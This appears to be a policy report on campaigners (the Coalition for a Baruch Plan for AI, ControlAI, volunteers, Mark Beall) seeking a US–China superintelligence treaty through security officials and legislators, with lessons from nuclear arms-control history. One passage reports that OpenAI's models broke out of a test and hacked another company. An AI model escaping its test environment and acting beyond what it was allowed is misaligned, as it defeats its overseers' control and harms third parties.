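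One binding international treaty on AI exists, the Council of Europe's 2024 Framework Convention, which covers human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It excludes national defence and lets governments exempt activities that protect their national security interests, so security agencies could accept it while giving up almost nothing. The treaty that superintelligence campaigners want would cover classified projects, because a government could otherwise train a forbidden system in a military laboratory.

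Clayton's next chance to propose a change is the Force's recommendations, due in February 2027. He could advise Trump to put a security official in the dialogue with China, or ask the intelligence agencies to assess whether they could monitor a limit on training. Either step would give an American agency its first explicit task related to an AI agreement, and Clayton could recommend both without endorsing a treaty.

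## Campaigners' own accounts of approaching security officials

An outsider who wants Clayton to recommend a treaty has to reach him, or someone he or Trump listens to. A few campaigners have written about trying to do this. The most detailed account comes from the Coalition for a Baruch Plan for AI, a small Italian non-profit that tries to persuade the people around Trump. Others brief legislators, describing superintelligence as a threat to national security, or collect signatures from retired security leaders. The campaigners wrote most of these accounts for donors, volunteers or colleagues, and nobody outside their groups appears to have checked the figures.

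### The dozen people around Trump

Rufo Guerreschi, an Italian activist and technology entrepreneur, founded the coalition in July 2024 and named it after the Baruch Plan, the 1946 American proposal for international control of nuclear technology. He originally planned to recruit NGOs and then states, which would together create a global AI organisation, according to the Trustless Computing Association's *Announcement of the Coalition for a Baruch Plan of AI*. By the end of 2025 he had stopped trying to recruit states in general and was concentrating on people who might influence Trump.

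Guerreschi reasons that no AI treaty is worth much unless the United States and China both join. Xi has called for global AI governance since 2023, so Guerreschi treats Trump as the obstacle and believes that about a dozen people could influence him. In a 2025 appeal for funds, the coalition estimated that three or four of them acting together would be enough. It gave itself a 5–15% chance of influencing Trump, and gave Trump, once influenced, a 10–30% chance of success. The product is 0.5–4.5%, and the coalition put its overall odds at 1–3%. The inputs are guesses, and even 10% looks generous for Trump's chance of success, which would require Xi's consent, inspection terms that both governments could accept, and a two-thirds vote in the Senate.

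The coalition's main product is a 356-page strategic memo, published in December 2025 and updated in August 2026. It draws on 667 sources to profile at least 14 people, describing each person's interests, philosophy and predictions about AI, and suggests how to persuade them. Profiling officials like this raises a separate ethical question. The memo also covers how to negotiate and enforce a treaty that would prevent both superintelligence and authoritarian rule.

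Most of the people on the coalition's lists are politicians, technology executives or media figures, such as Vice President JD Vance, Elon Musk, Sam Altman, Steve Bannon and Joe Rogan. The lists also include Pope Leo XIV. The coalition named only one head of a security agency, Tulsi Gabbard, who was then DNI. Clayton has since replaced her, so a profile of her beliefs is now useful only if Trump still talks to her. Any campaign built around individuals has this weakness, because they can leave office.

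David Sacks was also on the list. His reported role in weakening Trump's June order suggests the coalition was right that he can change the president's mind. But he would presumably dislike a treaty that stopped companies from training models even more than he disliked mandatory testing.

The plan for early 2026 was to get three or four of these people to approach Trump together in private before he met Xi and present the treaty as his signature achievement and as "peace through strength". By May the coalition was addressing Trump in an open letter instead, which suggests that the private approach had not been arranged.

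The coalition has some links to the intelligence world. Guerreschi lists among his advisers a "Former NSA Chief Cryptologist and former official at TAO", which may describe one person or two. TAO, or Tailored Access Operations, was the NSA's hacking unit. Elsewhere in the same post he writes of advisers "from the NSA", which a hurried reader could take to mean that the agency supports him. A retired cryptologist could give good advice on monitoring equipment that neither side can tamper with, but that doesn't mean the same person can get a campaigner a meeting with the NSA's director.

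The Coalition for a Baruch Plan for AI spends about $7,500 a month on one full-time director and a part-time chief operating officer, and has no office. It says its work so far has relied on $70,000 in grants and about 2,000 hours of unpaid labour. Most of the money came from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which promised another $45,000 in mid-2026. In the autumn Guerreschi was seeking $30,000 for the next 90 days and asking larger funders for about $800,000 over 18 months. He had already complained that fundraising and overheads took up far too much of his time.

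### Counting the October 2025 tour

In October 2025 Guerreschi toured the San Francisco Bay Area and Washington to meet people who could introduce him to his targets. He had expected 15 to 20 contacts and reported more than 85. He and the coalition have since described the same trip in several ways:

| Account of the tour | Total | AI company staff | Washington contacts |
|---|---|---|---|
| First update to donors | none given | 26+ meetings | 16+ researchers and staff who know AI policymakers |
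| Next update to donors | 85+ contacts | 23 officials | 18 "national security establishment engagements" |
| Guerreschi's reply to a reader on LessWrong | 85+ meetings | 23 officials | 8 national-security contacts and 4 intelligence officials |

The security figures could be consistent. Twelve people might have met him 18 times between them, or the 18 might include think-tank staff whom he left out of the 12. But he doesn't define an engagement or a contact, so a contact might be an hour in someone's office or an exchange of business cards after a panel. One account also lists 85 contacts where another lists 85 meetings.

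The cost figure is ambiguous in the same way. The coalition says it paid about $180 per "high-value meeting". If all 85 meetings were high-value, the tour cost roughly $15,300. If only the 23 company officials and the 18 security engagements qualified, it cost about $7,400. Either sum is cheap by Washington standards, but a donor can't tell which is correct.

None of the counts includes the officials' agencies or ranks, distinguishes serving officials from retired ones, or describes what the officials said. Other campaigners could have learned from the officials' objections. But Guerreschi may have good reasons to keep them private, since officials are unlikely to agree to another conversation if they find the last one described on a fundraising page.

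Guerreschi's count of routes to his targets is more useful. After the tour he claimed to have a path to two of ten primary targets through someone who could introduce him. By autumn 2026 he claimed "working channels" to four of twelve. That is progress if the two terms mean the same thing, but having a channel to a target's adviser is still far from getting the target to urge Trump to sign a treaty. He had also aimed to hold five to eight substantive meetings with the influencers themselves in 2026, but his later updates to donors don't give the number held.

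In September 2026 the coalition held a roundtable in Washington. Guerreschi had planned it with a local co-host and hoped to attract envoys from the State Department, the Commerce Department or the White House science office. State was a sensible choice because it controls treaty talks, but his list included no security agency. Afterwards he turned the programme into private consultations on what a US–China treaty should contain, citing unspecified lessons from the roundtable. Officials can attend private discussions more easily than public ones, but outsiders will find it harder to judge the results.

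On 14 September, Trump called the idea of AI taking over the world a "hoax" and blamed China for the political backlash, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Democratic leaders panic and GOP divides as AI fears spread* (2026). Less than two weeks later, he agreed with Xi to set up an AI dialogue and an incident channel. His posts are therefore a poor guide to what he will sign, though this agreement was small and required little of him.

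### Doubts on LessWrong and the founder's replies

When Guerreschi described the campaign on LessWrong, a forum popular with people who work on AI safety, one reader told him it would fail while Trump was in office. The reader believed that companies with far more money than the coalition were buying Trump's AI policy, and that campaigners should try to remove him from office instead. Guerreschi replied that removal was very unlikely and would put Vance, another of the campaign's targets, in charge. He also pointed to the coalition's website, which listed 22 reasons Trump might be persuaded.

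The reader challenged one of those reasons, that a president with approval ratings of around 36% needs a dramatic achievement. They argued that a gambler about to lose his house also badly needs to win, but nobody should expect him to start making good bets. The objection is strong. Even if Trump wants a historic deal, he could look for it in trade, Taiwan or Iran. Guerreschi replied that trusted people could get Trump to agree for the wrong reasons, including vanity. That is possible, but it makes the plan depend entirely on people Guerreschi has yet to recruit.

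Another reader liked the idea, thought it neglected and planned to donate, but worried that AI safety campaigners tend to be odd and badly connected, and so unsuited to persuading powerful people. Guerreschi answered that he had grown up wealthy in Italy, come second in a national golf championship and spent years among the rich in Sardinia and Miami Beach. He mentioned contacts near Mar-a-Lago, Trump's Florida home, and at the Vatican, cited the tour figures as proof and offered further details in confidence. He added that he lacked staff.

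His answer addresses whether he can get meetings with officials, and the tour figures support him on that, even if he counted loosely. They don't show that anyone he met changed their mind. An independent opinion would help donors judge this. When the donation site Manifund approved the $10,000 grant that made up the rest of the coalition's funding, the grantmaker behind it promised to explain his reasons the next day. About a year later, Guerreschi was still asking him for the explanation, and wrote that it would be the most useful thing on the page.

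### ControlAI's briefings for legislators

ControlAI (2026), a non-profit that wants a worldwide ban on superintelligence, has mainly approached elected legislators. It began in Britain, with fewer than 15 staff, by contacting every member of Parliament without an introduction. By its own count, about half of the British lawmakers it briefs go on to support its campaign, and it had more than 110 supporters by January 2026. ControlAI's *Superintelligent AI* puts the number at over 125, with more than 30 in Canada. ControlAI also claims to have briefed more than 400 lawmakers in four countries, as well as the British prime minister's office.

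These figures are easier to check than the coalition's, because the group publishes the supporters' names and journalists can contact them. The two houses of the British Parliament have over 1,400 members, so fewer than a tenth have signed. Members who accept a briefing are probably more worried about AI than those who don't, so the rest would not necessarily sign at the same rate if briefed. The demand is also much milder than the group's own goal of banning superintelligence. A Guardian headline of December 2025 described the lawmakers as joining a call to regulate the most powerful AI systems.

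ControlAI had briefed more than 90 US congressional offices by March 2026. It now counts over 100 briefings of members and staff since mid-2025, along with more than 195,000 messages that constituents sent to their representatives through its tools. In the briefings total, a meeting with a junior aide counts the same as one with a senator. Meeting aides may still be worthwhile, because they often write the memos that senators read.

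ControlAI presents superintelligence as a national-security threat because, it argues, governments will accept the burdens of stopping it only if they take it at least as seriously as nuclear war. They could then pass national bans and make agreements modelled on nuclear non-proliferation, with inspections and sanctions. Security agencies would play a large part in this, but ControlAI first tries to win over the politicians who instruct them.

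A parliamentary amendment can lead a security agency to consider the issue without campaigners meeting its staff. One of ControlAI's supporters in Parliament proposed an amendment to a cybersecurity bill that described superintelligent AI as systems that can compromise national security on their own, escape human oversight and upset international stability. A minister answering an amendment normally asks officials for advice, and on this subject some of it would probably come from the National Cyber Security Centre. The officials might well advise against the amendment, but they would have had to consider the question, and the minister would have to answer in public.

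### A volunteer's briefing sheet for Congress

In the United States, some volunteers ask legislators to involve specific security agencies. Alon Torres's *Congressional Briefing Printouts* (2026) provides two documents for meetings with congressional offices, made with resources from ControlAI and the campaign group PauseAI. One is a four-page handout for legislators to keep, Torres's *AI Safety Briefing* (2026). It recommends that they request a classified briefing on AI risks from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, and that they direct the Defense Department and the Department of Homeland Security to use existing powers to prohibit the most dangerous AI. It also recommends that they support a treaty against superintelligence, with an international body that would approve training runs and inspect data centres.

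Torres argues that security agencies should be in charge because they exist to prevent threats and have no duty to promote industry, they already hold the legal authority, and they can act faster than Congress could create a new regulator.

The point about speed is fair, but the one about incentives is doubtful, especially for the Defense Department, which buys AI and wants more of it. The Los Angeles Times reported that the department posted a graphic in September 2026 promoting "AI-First" and "Americanism, not effective altruism". Effective altruism is a philanthropic movement that has funded much of the work on AI risk, so the department was publicly opposing many of the people who worry about superintelligence.

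The claim about legal authority is weaker still. Torres mentions powers over dual-use technologies, meaning those with both civilian and military uses, but cites no statute that would let the Pentagon stop an American company from training a model in the United States. The main American controls on dual-use technology cover exports, and the Commerce Department runs them. In July 2026, two members of Congress introduced a bill to let Homeland Security order emergency action against dangerous AI systems, in consultation with the Commerce secretary and the DNI, according to *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026), from Rep. Ted Lieu's office. The sponsors evidently thought the department did not already have this power.

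The classified briefing is the most practical of Torres's requests. On 14 September 2026 Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, demanded one for all senators, according to The Straits Times' *Alarm over AI grows as a divided US Congress struggles to act*. He wanted it to cover the testing of advanced models, Chinese access to chips and AI-enabled cyberattacks on American infrastructure. Nothing connects Schumer's demand to Torres's handout. Such a briefing could also disappoint a campaigner, because two of the three topics concern a foreign rival and attackers, and senators could come out more eager to race.

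Torres also wrote the *Meeting Cheat Sheet* for volunteers to use during a meeting. It divides 30 minutes into an opening, a list of worried experts, key ideas, solutions and the final request. It advises volunteers to admit what they don't know, accept a coffee if offered one and keep the same message for every audience. Staff in Congress talk to one another, so a volunteer who told one office about Chinese spies and the next about human extinction would soon lose credibility. The advice to keep one message is the opposite of the coalition's method, which fits each letter to the recipient's worldview.

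The cheat sheet also shows how easily claims change as campaigners pass them on. It cites ControlAI's lessons from briefing more than 140 lawmakers as lessons from "140+ congressional briefings", although ControlAI had counted only about 90 American offices a month earlier. Another line reads "Former NSA + former CJCS signed". Torres means a former national security adviser and a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, but a volunteer could easily tell a Senate aide that someone from the National Security Agency had signed.

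### Mark Beall's case for a treaty and for American dominance

Mark Beall worked on AI at the Pentagon and now handles government affairs for the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group in Washington. In June 2025 he testified to the House committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party, where he raised the idea of an AI treaty alongside proposals that hawkish members would like. Few people with his background have raised such a treaty before Congress.

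He told the committee that the United States was in two races. One was the contest with China for commercial and military advantage, which he wanted America to win. The other was a race towards superintelligence, which he described as humanity against its own creation and which no country could win. He recommended keeping American technology out of Chinese hands, deregulating and speeding up AI's adoption by soldiers and intelligence officers, and preparing for superintelligence. As part of that preparation, he said the United States "may need" a treaty and should be open to a narrow dialogue with Beijing. If the two sides could arrange verification, he said, "then maybe there could be a deal".

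Beall had been much firmer about a treaty a few weeks before his testimony, when he spoke to technologists. In *DoD & AGI Preparedness* (2025), a recording of that talk, he said, "We need an AGI treaty", and thought that the United States probably needed a grand bargain with China. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do most things a person can, but Beall used it almost interchangeably with superintelligence.) He also wanted officials to draw up plans for nationalising AI development in case it threatened the constitutional order, an idea he did not repeat to the committee. In his testimony he asked only for talks and allowed that they might lead to something, so citing it as a former Pentagon official's demand for a treaty overstates what he said there.

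The two-race argument is coherent in principle. An army can use AI to plan supply convoys or sort satellite pictures without anyone building superintelligence, so a government could speed up military uses and ban superintelligence. But both use the same kinds of chips in the same kinds of data centres, so a Chinese officer watching the United States build computing capacity for its forces could not easily tell which race it was for. The faster the Pentagon came to depend on AI, the more its generals would fear a cap on training, and a treaty would need their support in the Senate. Beall could reply that the committee would not have listened to anyone who wanted less military AI, and he may be right about that committee.

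Some members of Congress heard the warning. Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI* quotes Representative Dusty Johnson, who suspected that the hearing had "scared the hell out of" many of his colleagues. Representative Jill Tokuda asked Beall whether China or Russia might lose control of their AI systems, and whether a loss of control by any country could create an independent AI that the whole world would have to face. Her question is close to the strongest argument for a treaty, that an accident in Beijing would endanger Washington too. The blogger Zvi, in *Congress Asks Better Questions*, was encouraged by some of the questions but found that most of the talk was about democratic AI and the need to win.

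Beall has continued to make both arguments. At a House roundtable in April 2026, he warned that the country risked losing its competitive edge if Congress ignored key national-security concerns, according to *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026), from Rep. Dave Min's office. The account doesn't mention a treaty. The question of whether Americans might be engineering their own destruction came from Representative Eli Crane, a former Navy SEAL.

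A month later, as Trump met Xi, Beall argued for an agreement in a column, *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China* (2026). He had recently met Communist Party advisers and the directors of AI laboratories in Beijing. As a former official, he was free to ask how the other side thinks. Beall told one counterpart that Washington and Moscow had needed more than a decade after the Cuban Missile Crisis to build nuclear coordination. The counterpart replied that it "did not end well for the Soviet Union". That answer matters for American campaigners who use arms control as their model, because it shows that at least one person in Beijing remembers the arrangement mainly for what happened to the weaker party.

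### What the retired security leaders signed

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns against the dangers of advanced AI, published its *Statement on Superintelligence*. The best-known security figures among the American signatories are Mike Mullen, a retired admiral who chaired the Joint Chiefs of Staff from 2007 to 2011, and Susan Rice, President Obama's national security adviser from 2013 to 2017. The abbreviations on Torres's cheat sheet refer to these two people.

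The one-sentence statement calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and controllably and the public strongly supports it. It doesn't mention a treaty or China, or specify who would impose the ban or how anyone would check it. Mullen and Rice could therefore stand by their signatures and still oppose the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft, for example because it would put Chinese inspectors in American data centres.

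The generals Senator Feinstein quoted in support of New START had judged a specific treaty. A senator today could say only that Mullen thinks superintelligence is dangerous enough to ban. That might help start talks, but it would be much less useful once opponents asked whether China would cheat. Rice served Democratic presidents, so her name is unlikely to impress Trump. He may care more that Steve Bannon, his former chief strategist and one of the coalition's targets, signed the same statement.

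The British case is similar. Lord Browne of Ladyton, a former defence secretary, has endorsed ControlAI's campaign, warning that superintelligence could be catastrophic and that "control must come first". On the same page, ControlAI quotes an explicit request for an international agreement between governments, but it comes from Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland and UN human rights chief. When Torres revised his *AI Safety Briefing* in April 2026, six months after the statement, he had every reason to cite a letter from former security officials asking for a treaty, if one existed, but he cited the statement instead.

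### Who persuaded Congress in September 2026?

On 3 September 2026, Bernie Sanders announced a bill for a permanent ban on superintelligence, and Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) called him the first prominent American politician to propose one. Five days later, *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reported on bills in both the United States and Britain. ControlAI had been asking for such laws in both countries for over a year, so it would be natural for the group to take some of the credit.

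Other explanations for the alarm in Congress are at least as good. Journalists mostly attribute it to Jacob Coxon, a researcher who left Anthropic on 8 September and accused AI companies of gambling with people's lives. A policy adviser quoted in the Hindustan Times' *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat* thought most politicians were hearing from a researcher for the first time. If so, a year of briefings had not reached them or had made little impression. Coxon's resignation can't explain Sanders's bill, because Sanders announced the bill first. OpenAI had disclosed in July that its models had broken out of a test and hacked another company, and that disclosure may have influenced Sanders more than any campaigner did.

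ControlAI's figures are good evidence that its staff worked hard and that many offices agreed to meet them, and its documents show exactly how it presents the danger. To find out whether the briefings changed anything, the group could publish the date of each one and compare those offices with similar ones it had not yet visited. Even then, the offices that agreed to a meeting might already have been worried. A fairer test would be to approach legislators in random order and see whether those reached early acted sooner. This would take little extra work, since the group plans to contact all of them anyway.

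Nobody could run that test on a security agency, because legislators sponsor bills and vote in public, while an intelligence analyst's change of mind appears, if anywhere, in a secret paper. Guerreschi may have said something in October 2025 that one of his four intelligence officials later repeated to a superior, but he would probably learn of it only from a declassified memo or a memoir.

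## Arms-control history: when security agencies helped or blocked a treaty

The US government has declassified many of the memos behind its nuclear treaties, so historians can sometimes trace a general's change of mind that campaigners could not have seen at the time. In the clearest example, the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, advised against a ban on nuclear tests in April 1963. That August they supported one, provided that the United States kept testing underground, which it did about 700 times.

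Such a condition is a side payment, a concession to a security agency or its political allies in return for not opposing a treaty. American presidents have made these concessions for several treaties but have not always secured the treaty.

### The Baruch Plan of 1946

Guerreschi named his coalition after the plan that Bernard Baruch, a financier, presented to the United Nations in June 1946. Under the plan, an international authority would have controlled the dangerous parts of the atomic industry everywhere, and the United States would have given up its bombs once the controls were working. ControlAI's *Cold War to Code War* (2024) explains that no state could have used a Security Council veto to block punishment for a violation.

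American military leaders wanted to keep the bomb until inspection had been shown to work. Baruch asked the service chiefs for their views. Dwight Eisenhower, then the Army's chief of staff, favoured international control but feared that a hurried ban would leave nothing to restrain a country that broke it. The plan addressed this concern by putting American disarmament last. The chiefs also went ahead with their atomic tests. They had begun planning in November 1945 to explode atomic bombs near warships, and President Truman approved the tests in January 1946 (Norris and Cochran, *United States Nuclear Tests*, 1994). Both explosions took place at Bikini Atoll within six weeks of Baruch's speech.

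The Soviet Union wanted the opposite order, in which the United States would destroy its bombs before any controls began. Lavrenty Beria, Stalin's longtime secret police chief, was already running a Soviet bomb project. Soviet diplomats abstained when the UN's atomic energy commission approved the plan in December 1946, and it got no further in the Security Council.

American generals were probably not the reason the Baruch Plan failed. Stalin wanted a bomb, and it is hard to think of inspection terms he would have accepted. But the plan's order of steps is relevant to an AI treaty, because it asked the weaker side to open its territory and stop its work while the stronger side kept its weapons. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty would make both sides stop at the same time, but a Chinese general could still object that it would preserve the American lead.

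### How the Joint Chiefs came to support the 1963 test ban

In the 1950s, open-air nuclear tests spread radioactive fallout around the world. An American test in 1954 contaminated the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the men died. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union began negotiating a ban on all tests in 1958.

The talks stalled over inspections, as Burr and Montford (2003) recount in *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963*. Instruments could not always distinguish a small underground explosion from an earthquake, so the Americans wanted to send inspectors to suspicious sites. Kennedy's officials thought eight to ten visits a year would be enough, and Kennedy would consider five or six. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, would allow only two or three.

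The Joint Chiefs of Staff opposed a ban on these terms. In April 1963 they warned Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, that Soviet scientists could develop new weapons through underground tests too small for American instruments to detect (Joint Chiefs of Staff, 1963). They argued that only "an energetic test program in all environments" could keep the United States ahead. Burr and Montford judge that the Chiefs would have doomed a treaty if they had testified against it in the Senate.

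On 2 July Khrushchev proposed a ban that exempted underground tests. It removed the Chiefs' main objection because nobody would need to inspect Soviet territory for small explosions, but they still had doubts. At a meeting on 9 July their chairman, General Maxwell Taylor, suggested another government study of whether such a ban would benefit the United States. McNamara thought a formal discussion undesirable at that moment, and Kennedy agreed. *Negotiating the Limited Test Ban Treaty*, published by Arms Control Wonk, quotes notes taken at the meeting by Glenn Seaborg, chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission.

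A week later, in the *Unsigned Memorandum to McNamara, July 16* (1963), the Chiefs called a treaty of the kind Khrushchev proposed "militarily disadvantageous" and concluded that only "overriding nonmilitary considerations" could justify it. They thought the Soviet Union could probably get away with some underwater tests, occasional tests high above remote parts of the southern hemisphere, and even a very large explosion in outer space.

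Kennedy then spoke to each of the Chiefs separately and met them as a group on 23 July. According to Seaborg, Kennedy reportedly asked them to weigh political as well as military considerations. The three governments signed the treaty on 5 August, and the Chiefs endorsed it a week later.

The Joint Chiefs' view of the technology had barely changed in those four weeks. In the *JCS Statement on the Three-Environment Nuclear Test Ban Treaty, August 12*, they still thought that the Soviet Union was ahead in very large weapons and that the United States could not catch up under the treaty. But they now called the likely Soviet gains from cheating "a relatively minor factor" if the United States took adequate precautions. They also thought that the treaty might deepen the quarrel between Moscow and Beijing and help slow the spread of nuclear weapons, and that these possibilities were important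 enough to offset the technical losses. Their greatest fear was that Western countries would relax and stop spending on defence.

The Chiefs therefore asked for four safeguards: a large underground testing programme, modern weapons laboratories, readiness to resume tests in the atmosphere, and better detection of Soviet tests. Although the Chiefs supported the treaty, General Thomas Power, whose Strategic Air Command flew the nuclear bombers, told senators that it was "not in the best interests of the U.S.", as Time reported. Taylor and the director of the CIA, John McCone, testified in favour of it.

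Senators wanted the president's own word on the safeguards, and their two party leaders, Mike Mansfield and Everett Dirksen, visited Kennedy and suggested that he restate his policy. His reply, *Letter to Senate Leaders Restating the Administration's Views* (Kennedy, 1963), gave eight "unqualified and unequivocal assurances". Four covered the Chiefs' safeguards, and most of the others answered political worries. For example, he promised that the treaty would not stop a president from using nuclear weapons in war, which Eisenhower had asked him to make clear, and that signing it alongside East Germany did not mean recognising that state.

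In *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty*, a report for Congress, Medalia (2009) considers these assurances instrumental in winning over Dirksen, the Republican leader, and through him the Senate. On 24 September the Senate approved the treaty by 80 votes to 19, 14 more than needed. The senators voted after reading Kennedy's letter, so the margin does not show whether the treaty would have passed if he had promised less.

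### What the safeguards cost

Kennedy's four promises had very different histories:

| What the Joint Chiefs wanted | What Kennedy promised | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| "Comprehensive, aggressive, and continuing" underground tests | Vigorous testing, with the staff and money for it | 683 American tests from 1964 to 1992 |
| Modern weapons laboratories | Strong laboratories and a vigorous weapons programme | The laboratories outlasted testing, and Congress gave them a new programme in 1993 to maintain the weapons without it |
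| Readiness to resume tests in the atmosphere promptly | A posture of readiness | President Ford settled for a "basic capability" in 1976, and Congress banned spending on it in 1993 |
| Better detection of foreign tests | More and better detection facilities, as required | The first Vela satellites, built to spot nuclear explosions, went up in October 1963 |

The figure of 683 is the sum of the yearly totals in the U.S. Department of Energy's *United States Nuclear Tests* (2015). It is two-thirds of the 1,026 tests the United States conducted, and leaves out another 22 held jointly with Britain after 1963. Norris and Cochran count 720 underground tests after the signing because they include the joint tests and those in the last months of 1963.

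The United States tested about 46 times a year from 1964 to 1968, up from an average of 19 a year in the 1950s by Norris and Cochran's count. The armed forces would surely have carried out many of these tests even if Kennedy had not promised to continue underground testing. They had tested only underground since November 1962, and without a treaty they would probably have resumed atmospheric testing as well. But the Senate had relied on Kennedy's promise, and a later president would have had to break it to stop underground testing. For nearly thirty years, this gave the weapons laboratories a strong argument against stopping.

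The tests also improved American weapons. In 1971 a senior Pentagon official, Carl Walske, told a Senate subcommittee that without the tests since 1963, the Poseidon and Minuteman III missiles might have been only a fraction as effective. These were the first American missiles to carry several warheads aimed at separate targets, a capability that made the arms race considerably worse. Seaborg wrote that supporting the safeguards may have won the Chiefs' favourable testimony, but at "a very heavy price for the cause of disarmament".

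The treaty still achieved its most popular aim. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing in the open air, although France and China, which never signed, held dozens of atmospheric tests afterward. This was a very good result for parents worried about fallout in milk, but a poor one for people who wanted to slow the development of nuclear weapons because, as Burr and Montford observe, the treaty made underground testing routine.

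Unlike the others, the fourth safeguard directly supported the treaty. The Air Force and the Atomic Energy Commission had been developing Vela before 1963, so Kennedy's promise did not create the programme. But money for detecting explosions made cheating harder and gave the agencies doing that work a reason to favour the treaty.

### SALT II and the listening posts in Iran

In the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT), the United States and the Soviet Union limited their long-range missiles and agreed to check on each other by national technical means. Some of the best American equipment for this was at two CIA listening posts in northern Iran. The posts collected telemetry, the radio signals that a missile sends back during a test flight, which reveal a good deal about its size and performance. The United States had lost both posts in the Iranian revolution by early March 1979. In June,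 President Carter and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed SALT II, which restricted new types of missile and so depended on knowing what the Soviet Union was testing.

Senators immediately asked how long the United States would take to recover its lost monitoring capability. Stansfield Turner, the CIA director, told them it would not regain everything until about 1984. Harold Brown, the defence secretary, thought it could recover enough to verify the treaty in about a year. They could both be right, because verification did not require everything that had been lost, but a sceptic could quote Turner's estimate alone. John Glenn, a Democratic senator who might otherwise have been an easy vote for Carter, withheld his support because of concerns about monitoring.

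The Joint Chiefs supported SALT II as a "modest but useful" step, but they also wanted new weapons. Days before he signed the treaty, Carter approved the MX, a large new missile that could carry ten warheads. General Edward Rowny, the Chiefs' representative at the talks, nevertheless retired in protest and testified against the treaty.

An intelligence finding then damaged the treaty's chances by accident. In August 1979 American analysts identified a Soviet combat brigade in Cuba, and the chairman of the Foreign Relations Committee made the finding public. Senators put off the treaty while the administration demanded an explanation. Soviet troops turned out to have been there since the early 1960s. In December the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan, and in January Carter asked the Senate to postpone the debate. The Senate never voted on the treaty, though both countries mostly kept to its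 limits until 1986.

The invasion ended the treaty's remaining chances, so nobody can know whether senators would have accepted Brown's assurance. But the episode shows that a monitoring promise can be fragile when it depends on equipment in a third country. An intelligence agency monitoring an AI treaty from an ally's territory could lose its access just as suddenly.

### The Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty of 1999

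The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty would ban every nuclear explosion, including those underground. President Clinton signed it in 1996, four years after the United States had stopped testing, and offered the military updated safeguards. The laboratories would keep the weapons reliable through experiments and computer models, and the government would improve its monitoring and keep the ability to resume testing. Every year the defence and energy secretaries would certify that the weapons worked. If they could not certify this, and the president decided that tests were necessary, he would withdraw from the treaty.

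General Henry Shelton, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, told senators in October 1999 that the Chiefs supported the treaty "with the safeguards package". Joe Biden, then a senator, wanted to make the package stronger than Kennedy's. He argued that conditions the Senate attached to its consent would bind later presidents, which a president's assurances could not do. According to Medalia, the Senate adopted the safeguards without objection. Jesse Helms, who led the opposition, said he had no problem with them.

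The Senate then rejected the treaty by 51 votes to 48, with only four Republicans voting for it. Nobody disputed the side payment Clinton had offered, but it won over hardly any of his opponents.

Their main stated objections were that other countries could cheat and that the United States could not trust its weapons without testing them. Days before the vote, The Washington Post reported that the CIA could not monitor very small Russian tests precisely enough to verify compliance. This was a real problem because the treaty banned explosions of any size. It is harder to judge whether the CIA's doubts changed many votes. The Republican leadership had scheduled the debate at short notice, several months after trying to remove Clinton from office, and a senator who wanted to defeat him could use those doubts as a respectable reason to oppose the treaty.

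Four former chairmen of the Joint Chiefs supported the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty, while six former defence secretaries who had served Republican presidents opposed it. Clinton later asked one of the chairmen, General John Shalikashvili, to study the senators' concerns. In 2001 Shalikashvili recommended steps on monitoring and weapons maintenance that required no change to the treaty, but the Senate has not voted on the treaty again. According to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Testing and Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty (CTBT) Timeline*, 178 states have ratified the treaty, but it cannot enter into force until eight more do, including the United States.

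### New START and the promise of new weapons

Medalia wrote in 2009 that senators' votes on a treaty often change through bargaining but rarely through debate. He was writing about a second attempt at the test ban, but the point also applied to New START the following year. Jon Kyl, the Republican senator who had followed the negotiations in Geneva with Feinstein, wanted more money for the ageing laboratories and factories that maintain American nuclear weapons. President Obama promised these sites about $85 billion over ten years. In December 2010 the directors of the three main weapons laboratories wrote that they were very pleased with his plan.

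Kyl voted against the treaty anyway, but 13 other Republicans voted for it, and Obama could not have reached two-thirds of the Senate without them. The money may have persuaded some of them directly, and it gave all of them an answer to voters who thought the treaty weak. The military's backing, which Feinstein had emphasised in her speech, gave them another answer. Historians can't easily separate the effect of the money from that of the military's backing, because Obama offered the money before the vote and the generals supported both the treaty and the spending.

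Congress did not provide the whole amount on schedule because it imposed general spending limits in 2011. But the effort to replace American warheads, missiles, bombers and submarines grew far beyond what Obama had promised Kyl. In 2025 the Congressional Budget Office estimated that operating and modernising the country's nuclear forces would cost $946 billion over ten years. New START expired in February 2026, and the spending continues. A side payment can last longer than the treaty it was meant to secure, because factories and laboratories gain staff, contracts and supporters in Congress.

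### Landmines: retired generals against serving ones

Campaigners for an AI treaty have so far recruited mostly retired security leaders, such as Mike Mullen and Lord Browne. The campaign to ban landmines shows how much retired leaders can achieve when serving officers disagree with them.

In April 1996, 15 retired American officers signed an open letter to President Clinton in The New York Times. They argued that a ban on anti-personnel mines would be both humane and militarily responsible. The signers included Norman Schwarzkopf, who had commanded the coalition forces in the 1991 Gulf War, and David Jones, who had chaired the Joint Chiefs during the SALT II debate.

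The serving commanders wanted to keep their landmines, above all to slow a North Korean invasion of South Korea. In July 1997 all the Joint Chiefs and ten regional and functional commanders signed a letter opposing a ban. When governments met in Oslo that September to finish the treaty, Clinton's negotiators asked for an exception for Korea and another for the mines that protect anti-tank weapons. The other governments refused, and on 17 September Clinton announced that he could not sign.

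The retired generals may have had some influence. Clinton also promised to stop using anti-personnel mines outside Korea by 2003, although George W. Bush later changed the policy. But Clinton would not overrule his serving commanders on a weapon they said their troops needed. He had never served in the military, which made a fight with them especially politically damaging.

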